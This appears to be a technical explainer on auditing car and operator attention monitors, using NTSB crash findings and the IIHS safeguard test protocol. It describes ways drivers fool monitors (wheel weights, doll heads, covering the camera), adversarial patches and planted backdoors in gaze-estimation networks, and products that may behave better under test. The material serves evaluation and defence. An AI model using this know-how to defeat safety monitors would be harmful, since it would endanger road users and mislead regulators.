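# Testing whether driver-attention and operator-monitoring systems can be fooled

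## What attention monitoring is for and who may defeat it

Attention monitoring is the use of sensors and software to check that the person in charge of a vehicle or machine is present, watching and ready to act. In cars, the equipment is called a driver monitoring system, and it does much of its monitoring while the car steers itself. In trains, trucks, trams and heavy machines, this is called operator monitoring. A monitor protects people only if it works on someone who is bored, tired or eager to evade it, and works as well on the road as it did in an examiner's test. Crash investigators, consumer bodies, regulators and security researchers test for this in different ways.

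### Partial automation and the job it leaves to the driver

A partial automation system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Engineers call this Level 2, after a scale published by the standards body SAE International. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on two BlueCruise crashes that killed three people. It describes the driver as responsible for everything except steering and speed, including spotting hazards and noticing when the automation has failed.

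Failures are hard to notice, partly because the limits of these systems are not obvious to the driver. The systems cannot cope with many common situations, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For example, above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the Ford cars from the two crashes, which holds speed and distance, does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because it feared that the cars would otherwise brake hard for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. A separate emergency braking system stays available, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

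The driver therefore has to watch the system, and the NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that people are bad at supervising machines for long periods. When IIHS (2022) announced its safeguard ratings, Alexandra Mueller, the scientist who led the work, said that waiting for a problem to occur is harder than doing all the driving, and that minds wander even in drivers who understand the system's limits. If she is right, better manuals and training will not be enough. The NTSB also reviews studies on real roads, which found that drivers using partial automation handle phones and screens more and look away for longer than they do when driving by hand. According to the IIHS ratings page, there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and IIHS treats it as a convenience feature that can create new risks.

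The monitor is the safeguard when attention drifts. The European Union now requires distraction warnings in all new cars, while the United States has no performance standard for these warnings.

A monitor infers attention from sensor measurements. A torque sensor in the steering measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and a touch-sensitive wheel detects skin contact. Switches in the seat and belt buckle indicate whether someone is sitting there and has buckled up. A cabin camera records the face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. None of these measures attention itself, and IIHS concedes that no technology can determine whether someone's mind is on the driving. Even perfect eye tracking would not show whether drivers had registered what they looked at. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021),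 which reviews more than 175 behavioural studies, describes a well-documented class of crash in which drivers looked towards an approaching motorcycle or car, failed to register it and pulled out.

When the monitor classes the driver as inattentive, it begins escalation, a sequence that runs from a first reminder through stronger alerts to slowing the vehicle and locking the driver out of the automation. In the crashed Fords, the first alert came after five continuous seconds of looking away. If the driver still did not look up, a continuous sound and a touch-based alert followed, and then the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop. The institute also wants a lockout that keeps a driver who ignores all of this from using the automation again until the next time the car starts. Tesla adopted an early form of lockout. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle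 safety regulator, closed an early investigation of Autopilot, it described a "strike out" rule under which drivers who did not respond to alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Lockout matters for circumvention because a driver who tries to fool the monitor and fails can lose access to the automation.

People who operate trains, trucks and machines face similar checks, some much older than the cabin camera. Their tasks differ, but they all have to act within a few seconds after a long stretch in which nothing happens.

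### Three failures that look alike afterwards

After a crash under partial automation, the car's log may list an inattentive driver as attentive. This can happen in three ways, and auditors who confuse them will recommend the wrong fix.

The monitor may have missed ordinary inattention in a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, when a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for one second in total, and spent the other four seconds looking at the centre screen. Data recovered by the NTSB show that the monitor classified him as attentive during those seconds, with medium to high confidence. Ford's timer counted only continuous time looking away, so each glance ahead reset it to zero. In the last 30 seconds, the driver looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds and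 received two alerts. He did not try to trick the monitor, which worked as Ford had designed it, but the design was too weak.

The user may have fooled the monitor on purpose. This is called circumvention, and it means making a monitor report attention or fitness that is absent, or making it stop checking. It can be a presentation attack, in which the user shows the sensor an artefact in place of the live person. Drivers in China have reportedly used doll heads this way against Tesla's camera (NDTV, *At $10, "The Rock" Will "Assist" You Drive Tesla, Fool Safety Cameras*).

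Or the monitor may be stricter when an examiner is in the car than when a customer is, much as Volkswagen's diesel engines polluted less in the laboratory than on the road. Detecting this requires comparing the monitor's behaviour under test with its behaviour in use, and the log of a single crash records only the latter.

Inattention that a monitor misses is easy to confuse with circumvention when the driver is inattentive on purpose. The NTSB separates disengaged drivers whose minds wander from those who misuse the system intentionally, for example by texting or watching videos. Its clearest case of misuse is a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone. He meant to stop watching the road, which is different from trying to deceive the monitor. The second Ford crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, is closer to circumvention because the monitor classed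 the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds, while she was probably using her phone. Investigators then put a stand-in driver in a car of the same model and found that the monitor could class a look at a phone as a look at the road. That error would have spared her an alert, but the NTSB did not find that she was trying to avoid one, so on this evidence the Philadelphia crash, like the one in San Antonio, is a case of missed inattention.

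These failures need different fixes. A missed glance pattern requires a better rule, such as one that adds up short looks away over a longer period. Preventing circumvention requires sensors that are harder to deceive, including liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the sensor. A product that behaves better under test can pass even improved tests if it can detect that it is being tested.

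### The driver and the maker as adversaries

Drivers who circumvent a monitor want the alerts to stop, and some will pay for it. Autoblog (2018) reported that the Autopilot Buddy, a Tesla accessory its seller marketed as a "nag reduction device", cost $199. These drivers do not need to understand the software, because they can tell from the alerts whether a trick has worked and try again on the next trip. They have access only to the cabin, so they can change what reaches the sensors but usually cannot change the code that interprets the signals. A seller can do the trial and error once and then sell the result to many drivers, who need no skill of their own.

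Not every driver sets out to defeat the monitoring system. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a survey of more than 1,000 drivers across the United States, found that they prefer partial automation with appropriate safeguards. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people behave in the third hour on a motorway, but these suggest that determined attackers are a minority. An auditor therefore needs results for ordinary lapses in attention as well as for attacks, and should not infer one from the other.

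The maker has other things to gain: permission to sell the car, a good safety rating, and customers who aren't annoyed by the alerts. A strict monitor earns the rating but irritates buyers, while one that is strict only during tests would earn the rating without irritating them. The maker also knows the test in advance, because IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) publicly sets out the speed, the light, the type of road and the order of the tester's actions. Publishing the protocol is good practice, since it lets makers improve and outsiders check the work, but it could also let a product recognise the routine, either by design or through software that has learned from many rehearsals of it.

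The two adversaries differ most in their access. The maker writes the software and can change it after the car has passed. Krisher, of the Associated Press, reported that a Tesla software update had let some drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without their hands on the wheel, and that NHTSA had ordered the company to disclose how many vehicles had received it. The update shows how far a monitor can differ from the version someone examined, though it was not a case of test recognition, which is a product's ability to detect that it is being tested.

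The maker often holds the evidence too. After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data with a tool that is not on sale. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have told whether BlueCruise was on. Ford cooperated, and the NTSB's findings do not accuse it of building a car that detected when it was being tested. But an auditor who suspected a maker of doing so would still have to ask that maker for the records.

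### Two meanings of "defeat device"

The phrase "defeat device" makes it easy to confuse these adversaries. When NHTSA ordered the company behind the Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it in June 2018, the legal news service Law360 ran the story under the headline *Tesla Autopilot Defeat Device Sales Halted By NHTSA*. In that headline, the device is an object that a driver buys. Readers who know the phrase from the diesel scandal will think of software that a maker hides in its own product. The US Environmental Protection Agency adds to the confusion by using the term for both such software and aftermarket parts that owners fit to disable pollution controls.

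Using "defeat device" for both a gadget from an online shop and a fraud by a manufacturer is unhelpful in an audit, because the culprit, evidence and remedy differ. NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory* (2018) on the Autopilot Buddy avoided the term, describing the product as "intended to circumvent" safety and driver attentiveness. That wording suggests using "circumvention product" for an object that someone sells to users, or that users improvise, to fool a monitor. "Defeat device" can then be kept for a design feature in the manufacturer's own product that weakens a required control outside test conditions.

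### What a claim of resistance has to specify

The claim that a monitor "resists circumvention" means very little on its own, because any monitor resists some attacks and probably none resists all of them. The claim becomes testable when the attacks, the effort behind them, the software version, the conditions and the error rate are specified.

Attacks come in classes, such as covering the camera, obscuring the face, deceiving the camera with an artefact or imitating hands on the wheel. A monitor's success against one class is no evidence of how it will perform against another. The effort an attack requires includes time, money, skill, inside knowledge and the number of attempts. A monitor that can be beaten in ten minutes with a household object is a widespread problem on the roads, while one that takes a laboratory a month to beat is not.

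How far a test result generalizes depends on the software version and the test conditions. IIHS rated the driver monitoring of BlueCruise in the 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E acceptable, the second-highest of its four grades, but rated the system as a whole poor. The NTSB found the monitoring in two 2022 cars of that model ineffective against distraction. Both findings can be correct. In the IIHS gaze tests, the driver looks away from the road and keeps looking away, whereas the driver in San Antonio kept glancing up. The software may also have differed; the IIHS table lists a version number for Tesla's systems but only model years for Ford's.

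Published tests leave out the error rate more often than any other part. The IIHS protocol is otherwise a good model. Testers record the software version, drive in daylight and dry weather on straight roads, and give the monitor 15 seconds to raise an alert. One of the tests covers a driver who is trying to fool the system, and testers run it three times and score the worst run. Three runs are enough to expose a monitor that usually fails, but they can easily miss one that fails occasionally. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that all three runs miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%. After n independent trials without a successful attack, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 63% for three trials and just under 5% for sixty. Real attackers learn from one attempt to the next, so their trials are not quite independent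 and the true rate could be higher.

The claim should also cover false alerts, because a monitor that sounded every few seconds would catch every attack but drivers would soon ignore it.

To take an invented example, suppose that the maker of a car called the Alder advertises that its "advanced cabin camera cannot be fooled". A testable version might run as follows:

> We bought 2027 Alders with software version 4.2 from ordinary dealers. Testers used partial automation on dry motorways, by day and by night, and tried to cover the camera, deceive it with an artefact, and imitate hands on the wheel. Each tester had one working day to prepare, $200 to spend and no access to the software. In 60 trials of each class of attack, no attack kept the automation running for more than 15 seconds without an alert. In 500 hours of attentive driving, the monitor gave fewer than 50 false alerts.

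The claim expires with version 4.3, and it does not cover rain, a better-funded attacker, or a driver who daydreams while looking at the road.

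## How a monitor decides that someone is attentive, and where each step can fail

A driver monitoring system infers attention in steps. It checks whether someone is in the seat, whether their hands are on the wheel, where their head and eyes point, whether their eyes are closing, and how long any sign of inattention has lasted. It then selects an alert. Each step passes a simplified result to the next, so an early error is hard to correct later. If the gaze software classifies a driver who is reading a phone as looking at the road, the timer for looking away never starts, and a stricter time limit would not help.

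Few cars use every step. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, reports that early partial automation systems sensed only hands on the wheel, and that makers moved to cameras as evidence emerged that drivers were fooling those sensors and as hands-free systems arrived. Testing by AAA, the American motoring organisation, suggests that cameras work much better than monitoring based on steering, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

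### Is someone there, and are hands on the wheel?

The presence check outputs "driver present" when the switches in the seat and the belt buckle are both closed. But an object can press the seat switch, and the belt can be latched with nobody wearing it. More detailed measurements leave less room for error. *Smart Driver Monitoring Robotic System to Enhance Road Safety* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to embed pressure sensors in the seat foam and track posture, since drivers readjust more often as they tire. An object would then have to imitate a person's movements as well as their weight.

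For hands, the usual input is torque, the twisting force on the steering column. The rule has this form:

> Hands are "on" if |torque| ≥ T at some moment in the last W seconds.

The maker chooses the threshold T and the window W. If T is low, road vibration can register as a hand, but if it is high, a driver who holds the wheel lightly gets false alerts. A long W prevents those alerts but gives someone with no hands on the wheel more time before the first reminder.

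A torque sensor detects turning force on the wheel, which something other than a hand can produce, however well the maker configures the sensor. Experts interviewed for a 2024 NHTSA technology review (by Prendez and colleagues, summarised by Deans and colleagues) named weights attached to the wheel as a known form of misuse. A touch-sensitive wheel measures the change in electrical capacitance that skin causes, so it registers a light grip that produces no torque. It still can't confirm that the contact is a hand, and neither sensor measures where the driver is looking.

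### Where do the head and eyes point?

The cabin camera uses near-infrared light, just beyond what people can see, so that it can illuminate the face at night without dazzling the driver. Software finds a face in the image, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and fits them to a three-dimensional model of a head. It then outputs the head's angles of yaw (left or right), pitch (up or down) and roll (tilt). This can fail in two ways. The software may detect a picture or a model of a head instead of the driver's face, because these also have eyes and a mouth in the right places. Head direction is also only a rough guide to eye direction, since people can look down without moving their heads.

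Gaze estimation tries to close the second gap. A neural network takes an image of the eyes or the whole face and returns a yaw and a pitch for the line of sight. The software then sorts this line into a zone of the car:

> Gaze is "road" if yaw lies between a₁ and a₂ and pitch lies between b₁ and b₂; otherwise it is "mirror", "screen", "lap" and so on.

Small errors in angle matter near the edges of a zone. If the estimate is off by 5°, the computed point of gaze misses by about 6 cm on a dashboard 70 cm from the driver's eyes (70 × tan 5°) and by more than 5 m on the road 60 m ahead. The software can therefore tell the road from the driver's lap quite reliably, but is much less likely to tell one car ahead from another. Errors at this step could explain why a Ford monitor classed a look at a phone by the NTSB's stand-in driver as a look at the road.

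Coarse zones are a sensible response, and the European distraction rule uses them. As Deans and colleagues explain it, the rule defines three areas relative to the car's roof, windscreen and windows. Its warnings depend on the third, the area in front of the driver that people look down at when using a phone.

A monitor can measure gaze angle correctly and still misjudge attention. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that people can shift attention without moving their eyes, and that the area of sharpest vision is only about 2° across. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, though they respond slowly when the vehicle ahead brakes. A monitor that relies on gaze can therefore miss that drivers who look away still see some of the road, and that drivers who look ahead may be "zoning out" on a familiar route.

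*Estimating Driver Field of View in Active Safety Systems* notes that current European attention warnings do not identify what the driver is looking at, and proposes inferring this by combining a driver-facing camera with a forward-facing one. This would slightly narrow the gap between gaze and attention. For example, the system might detect that the driver's gaze never reached a stationary car.

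### Are the eyes closing?

For drowsiness the camera measures how far apart the eyelids are. The best-known summary is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure:

> PERCLOS = time with the eyelids at least 80% closed ÷ length of the window × 100

If the eyes are mostly closed for 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. The measure suits slow changes because averaging over a minute smooths out ordinary blinks, but the averaging also smooths out brief sleep. A single three-second closure adds only 5 percentage points, and at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) the car travels 90 metres in that time. Monitors therefore need a second rule that times each closure. Deans and colleagues describe the RVS-350, a camera unit for existing vehicles, which warns after the eyes have been shut for two seconds. If the driver was talking or moving a lot just before, the unit waits four to seven seconds.

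Eyelid position, open or closed, is not proof of whether a driver is awake. The lids may be low because the driver is looking down or has naturally narrow eyes. According to its manual, the RVS-350 does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, so it fails for these drivers even when no one is trying to defeat it.

A review cited by Deans and colleagues lists published accuracy figures for image-based drowsiness detection ranging from about 72% to over 99%. Most of these figures come from laboratories, and many of the data sets contain acted behaviour, such as people pretending to yawn. The reference standard is also subjective. The European drowsiness rule requires a warning at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") of the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which people rate their own sleepiness.

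The older way to detect drowsiness is to monitor steering, because tired drivers make fewer small corrections and more large, fast ones. The European rule lets makers rely on this method. Under partial automation, though, the car does the steering, so the signal reflects the software's steering rather than the driver's. For this reason, Prendez and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for such cars.

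### How long has it lasted, and what alert follows?

The timer uses the sequence of zones to measure how long the driver has looked away. The simplest version counts the seconds while the eyes are off the road and resets to zero when they return. In the San Antonio crash, this kind of reset kept the Ford's timer from reaching its limit.

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A driver looks at a screen for 3.5 seconds, looks up for half a second, and repeats this three times. Three timers run on the same data:

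- The resetting timer gives an alert at 4 seconds and drops to zero at every look ahead.
- The window timer gives an alert when the eyes have been off the road for 6 of the last 10 seconds.
- The draining timer gives an alert at 4 seconds. It gains one second for each second off the road and loses two for each second on it.

| Time | What the eyes do | Resetting timer | Window timer | Draining timer |
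|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | Look up | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4.0 s | Return to screen | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 s | Look up | 3.5 | 7.0 (alert at 6.5 s) | 6.0 (alert at 5.5 s) |
| 8.0 s | Return to screen | 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 11.5 s | Look up | 3.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 12.0 s | Return to screen | 0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The driver has looked at the screen for 10.5 of the 12 seconds, and the resetting timer has produced no alert. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 315 metres in those 10.5 seconds. A driver could look away in this pattern without intending to deceive the system. An auditor who tests only long, unbroken looks away would give all three timers the same score.

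Accumulating off-road time can cause false alerts. Suppose a driver joining a motorway alternates between two seconds on the mirrors and one second on the road ahead. If mirrors count as "off road", the window timer gives an alert after eight seconds of careful driving. The draining timer gives no alert because it empties each time the driver looks ahead. A maker could leave the mirrors out of the count, but then the timer would also not count any glance that the software mistakes for a mirror check.

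In the last step, the system selects an alert based on the timer's value and often the car's speed. Under the European distraction rule, it must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h, with up to 1.5 seconds extra in difficult conditions. This step can fail because a glance up or a touch on the wheel ends many alerts, but shows only that the driver noticed the alert, not that they are watching the road.

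Makers also have to decide what the software does when it cannot read the driver's face. Software that treats an unreadable face as attentive can be defeated by covering the camera, while software that treats it as inattentive will repeatedly alert people in dark glasses. Mercedes-Benz chose the stricter rule for Drive Pilot, which lets the driver stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. According to the manual, the system becomes unavailable when the camera cannot capture the driver's eyes, for instance because of glasses that block infrared light. That restriction is reasonable for a luxury feature but would be harder to defend for a warning that every new car must have. The European rule for that warning is more lenient and lets drivers switch it off for the rest of a journey.

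### Attacks on gaze software in the laboratory

Small, calculated changes to an image can also completely change the output of a neural network that estimates gaze, even when the image looks much the same to a person.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested this on four published networks that work from ordinary webcam images. They picked a false gaze direction, 45° up or down and 45° to one side, and altered each image step by step to bring the network's output closer to it. In plain form, the attack solves this problem:

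The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises the angle between the network's output for x′ and the false target, while no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

The score is the angle between the output and the false target, so a small number means a successful attack. With ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, the angle averaged 0.60° for the network called Full-Face, 0.64° for Gaze-Net and 1.77° for RT-GENE. For the fourth network, CA-Net, it was around 37°. Xu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it may partly reflect the attack, which altered CA-Net's face and eye images independently although the network combines them.

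Guarding only the eye region would not help much. Changing only the eyes reduced the remaining angle for Full-Face to 0.28°, but changing only the areas outside the eyes, nose and mouth still reduced it to about 1°.

A driver cannot edit the pixels inside a car's camera, so the more relevant experiment used a patch, a single pattern covering part of the face in every image. Against Full-Face, the patch moved the gaze estimate to an average of 10° from the attack's target, or 38° when the researchers had smoothed the pattern heavily. They added the patch digitally and warned that a printed version might do worse, partly because printing changes the colours. A monitor can class a gaze as "road" without an exact angle, so an estimate 10° from the target may still fall within a broad zone.

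Retraining the networks on altered images helped some more than others. At a lower ε, the attack pushed Full-Face's output an average of 61° away from the true gaze before retraining and 51° after. For a version of RT-GENE trained on more varied images, the average fell from 58° to 25°.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a marker later triggers, and needs no calculation at the wheel. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a marker to some training images and relabelling those images with a false gaze direction. The trained network worked normally until the marker appeared. In a physical test, a webcam filmed four people as they followed a square around the corners of a desktop monitor. When they wore a piece of tape on the face as the trigger, each person's average estimate was between 1.0° and 1.7° from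 the planted direction. Without the tape, the averages were 9.8° to 18.9° away from it, as expected for people looking at the corners. *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, planted backdoors in networks that estimate head pose, so head angle is not automatically a safe check on gaze.

The monitor's maker could plant a backdoor, as could a supplier of training data or of a ready-made network, but a driver would find it very hard to. If the maker planted one to make the monitor more lenient outside test conditions, it would be a defeat device in the strict sense.

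SecureGaze is a method for finding backdoors. It searches for a small change to the input that makes the network report the same gaze direction for many different faces. The change required is much smaller in a backdoored network than in a clean one. Across 200 backdoored and 40 clean networks, it missed one backdoor and wrongly flagged five clean networks. It detects backdoors very well, but a false-alarm rate of 12.5% is a problem when backdoors are rare. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 7% of the flagged networks would have one. The method also requires the network itself and a set of clean images, and an auditor who has only bought the car does not have the network.

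Du and colleagues then tried an attack by someone who knows how the method works. Detection accuracy dropped to 67.5%, but the trigger's average error rose from 1.5° to 10.8°, and they judged the attack ineffective. That judgement looks too optimistic for a monitor with broad zones, for the same reason as with the patch.

Objects other than the intended trigger can also activate a physical backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that when the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, other accessories activated the backdoor about 20% of the time on average. This helps auditors, because misfires on drivers who aren't wearing the trigger leave traces in complaints and data.

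These experiments don't show that anyone can fool the monitor in a production car in these ways. They used colour webcams or phone cameras and research networks that the attackers could inspect. A car's infrared camera doesn't record ordinary colour, so a printed pattern may look quite different in its images. The manufacturer also keeps the software closed, and the monitor combines many frames and may use other sensors. These differences make the published attacks harder to transfer, but they don't prove that production systems are robust.

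Newer infrared attacks target cameras that read traffic signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) aims invisible light at these cameras, and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) does so with a rotating display whose patterns the attacker can change remotely. These attacks are relevant because cabin cameras depend on the same part of the spectrum, but neither paper tested a driver monitor. The NTSB's stand-in test is still closer to real driving than any of these experiments.

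### Checking that the face is alive

Liveness detection is meant to stop presentation attacks, which are much cruder than adversarial patterns. Most of the research comes from face recognition, where the attacker poses as a particular person. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) sorts the artefacts used in these attacks into printed photographs, replayed videos and three-dimensional masks. A driver monitor has a harder task in one respect, because the attacker can use any alert-looking face. But it can observe the driver for hours, while a phone has to decide within a second whether to unlock.

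Measuring depth is the most direct way to detect a flat image such as a photograph, which lacks the relief of a face. Riya and colleagues list the common methods: two cameras side by side, a projected pattern of infrared light, or a sensor that times how long light takes to return. Depth alone does not stop a mask or a model head, because these have the same relief as a face.

Reflectance checks test a face's material instead of its shape. They work because skin reflects infrared light differently from paper or plastic. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) used longer wavelengths than cabin cameras do, and detected almost all impersonation artefacts while rejecting very few real faces. These wavelengths require a different sensor from the silicon chips in ordinary cameras. The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland has developed a cheaper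 design for vehicles. It needs only one near-infrared camera and a small neural network, according to Biometric Update's *Swiss team claims to make stripped down biometric presentation attack detection*.

Near-infrared checks can raise many false alarms. In *Understanding Cross Domain Presentation Attack Detection for Visible Face Recognition* (2021), one network working from infrared images rejected 16% of real faces when set to let through only 1% of artefacts, and 12% when set to let through 5%. Someone unlocking a phone can try again after a false rejection. But if a car ran such a check once a minute at the stricter setting and acted on each result, the driver would face nearly ten false alarms an hour. Combining many frames should reduce this rate, but by less than if the errors in each frame were independent, because glasses or low sun can spoil every frame.

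Checking for blinks and micro-movements takes almost no extra work, since the camera already records them. The check can expose a still photograph or a doll, which has neither, but a replayed video can contain both. The 2020 survey also describes photographic masks that let the wearer's own blinks show through.

Challenge and response is stronger against recordings because an attacker doesn't know the right response in advance. *Presentation Attack Detection Methods based on Gaze Tracking and Pupil Dynamic* (2021) covers two forms, one that checks whether the person's gaze follows a prompt and one that checks whether the pupil reacts to light. Neither transfers easily to a moving car, because following a prompt takes the driver's eyes off the road and daylight constantly changes the size of the pupils. An attention alert already works as a weak challenge, since the driver must respond within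 seconds, but a driver who hears it can respond and then go back to using the artefact.

### Comparing sensors, and what the checks cost

With cross-checking, an attacker must fool several sensors at once. The software can check whether torque on the wheel coincides with a hand in the camera image, or whether the head sways when the car's motion sensors register a bend. If an attack beats one check 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, it beats both only 2% of the time. But cross-checking also causes more false alarms. If the checks wrongly reject an attentive driver 3% and 2% of the time, and either rejection triggers an alert, the combined false alarm rate is about 5%.

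This calculation assumes that the signals fail independently, which is doubtful. Head pose, gaze and eyelid closure usually come from one camera, so a single artefact or a patch of glare can corrupt all three. A seat sensor and a camera are less likely to fail for the same reason. How the software combines the sensors matters as much as how many there are. If either hands on the wheel or eyes on the road is enough to pass the check, a second sensor gives an attacker a second way to fool the system.

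The costs below are rough comparisons for a car that already has an infrared cabin camera.

| Check | Price | False alarms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Extra camera, projector or sensor | Obstructed or partly covered faces | Records the shape of the face and cabin |
| Near-infrared reflectance | Mostly software | High if the setting is strict | Little beyond the existing camera |
| Longer-wave infrared | Separate, costlier sensor | Low in the laboratory | A further kind of facial image |
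| Blinks and micro-movement | Software only | Glasses, unusual eyes, very still drivers | Reveals tiredness and perhaps illness |
| Challenge and response | Little hardware | Slow or distracted responses | Records reactions |
| Cross-checking | Low if the sensors are already there | Adds up across sensors | Combines data into a fuller record |

Liveness detection does not have to identify anyone. This matters in Europe, where the distraction rule allows cabin cameras but forbids the system to identify the person, and limits recording to what the system needs to function in a closed loop. Deans and colleagues read the same wording in the drowsiness rule as a ban on sharing the data outside the vehicle. Some fleet products, such as Seeing Machines' Guardian camera system for commercial vehicles, instead send events to human analysts, who might well recognise an artefact that software had accepted.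 However, this review requires sharing footage of drivers at work. A closed loop protects drivers' privacy better, but leaves an investigator with less evidence of what the camera recorded when the monitor was wrong.

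## A fixed track test step by step: the IIHS safeguards rating

A tester can learn a lot about a car's driver monitor without seeing its code, by misusing the system and timing its response. For the IIHS safeguards rating, testers do this by performing the same actions in every car, such as looking down or covering the cabin camera. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that of 14 partial automation systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal, eleven poor and none good.

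### Why IIHS wrote its own test

The United States had no official test. Krisher (2024) reported in *Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, and more rated ‘poor’ in automated driving test ratings* that IIHS was trying to fill a "regulatory void" left by NHTSA's inaction.

IIHS also doubted that the systems prevented crashes. Cyprus Mail's *Tesla rivals get low marks for automated driving technology* (2024) quotes its president, David Harkey, as saying that insurance claims were no lower for cars with these systems, whereas automatic emergency braking halves rear-end collisions. IIHS acknowledges that the claims data do not show whether the automation was on or what type of road the car was on, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by low-speed collisions elsewhere. A later IIHS study of police-reported crashes also found no benefit, but it too could not tell whether the systems were on. The benefit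 is therefore unproven, but these studies do not rule it out. Harkey told WTOP News, in *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried about distraction.

### The road, the light and the restart

The IIHS protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), specifies the test conditions in detail. The road must be flat and straight with clear lane lines, and testers do not drive in rain, snow, fog or smoke. Daylight must exceed 2,000 lux, a level that most overcast days reach. If the car faces the sun, the sun must be at least 15° above the horizon so that glare does not affect the cameras. Testers use the car's latest available software and adjust the seat and wheel so that the cabin camera has a clear view of the driver. They do not wear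 sunglasses in the gaze tests.

IIHS uses a closed track when it can. The car travels at 45 mph on the track and at the posted speed limit elsewhere. In tests where the driver looks away, a second person sits in the passenger seat and watches the road. Cameras film the driver, the wheel, the dashboard and the road ahead, and the driver announces each action so analysts can time the car's response from the video.

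Testers run almost every test three times and use the worst result. Between runs, the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it, gets back in and starts it again. This clears any lockout from the previous run, so each run starts from the same point. Because of this reset, the results are little guide to how a car responds to someone who keeps trying to fool it during a single journey.

### Tests 1 to 6

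The first six tests concern the monitor and its alerts.

| Test | What the driver does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Covers the camera, then tries to switch on the automation | It stays off, or an alert comes within 5 s of activation |
| 1b | Covers the camera while the automation is on | An alert within 10 s |
| 2a | Obscures their face, then tries to switch on the automation | It stays off, or an alert comes within 5 s of activation |
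| 2b | Obscures their face while the automation is on | An alert within 10 s |
| 3 | Looks down with the eyes only | An alert within 15 s |
| 4 | Lowers the head and eyes | An alert within 15 s |
| 5a | Watches the road but holds a phone-sized object in both hands | An alert within 15 s |
| 5b | Repeats 5a with a weight on the steering wheel | An alert within 15 s |
| 6 | Looks down and holds the object in both hands | Graded on the timing and strength of the response |

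In Tests 1 and 2, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road while testers cover the camera lens or the driver's face. This isolates how the software responds when it cannot see the face. The two Ford systems gave an alert immediately in both cases, while the BMW did not react in either.

A car earns no credit for tracking the eyes or head (Tests 3 and 4) unless it also passes both camera tests and at least one of the face tests. This rule is sensible because a driver could otherwise defeat an excellent eye tracker by covering the lens.

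Test 3 is harder than Test 4 for a monitor that tracks only the head, because the driver's face still points forward. The 15-second limit for both tests is generous, at several times what the European distraction rule allows. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 300 metres in that time.

Test 5a applies even to systems that allow hands-free driving. IIHS accepts that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but wants their hands free to grab it, because a driver holding a phone needs time to put it down.

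Test 5b checks whether the car can detect a driver who is, in the protocol's words, "trying to fool the system". It applies to any car that monitors the driver through the steering wheel. Testers first check that the weight does not switch the automation off, since there would then be nothing to measure. The driver watches the road throughout, so the test covers only deception of the wheel sensor, not the more dangerous case of a driver who deceives it in order to look elsewhere. No test uses a picture or model of a face to try to fool the camera.

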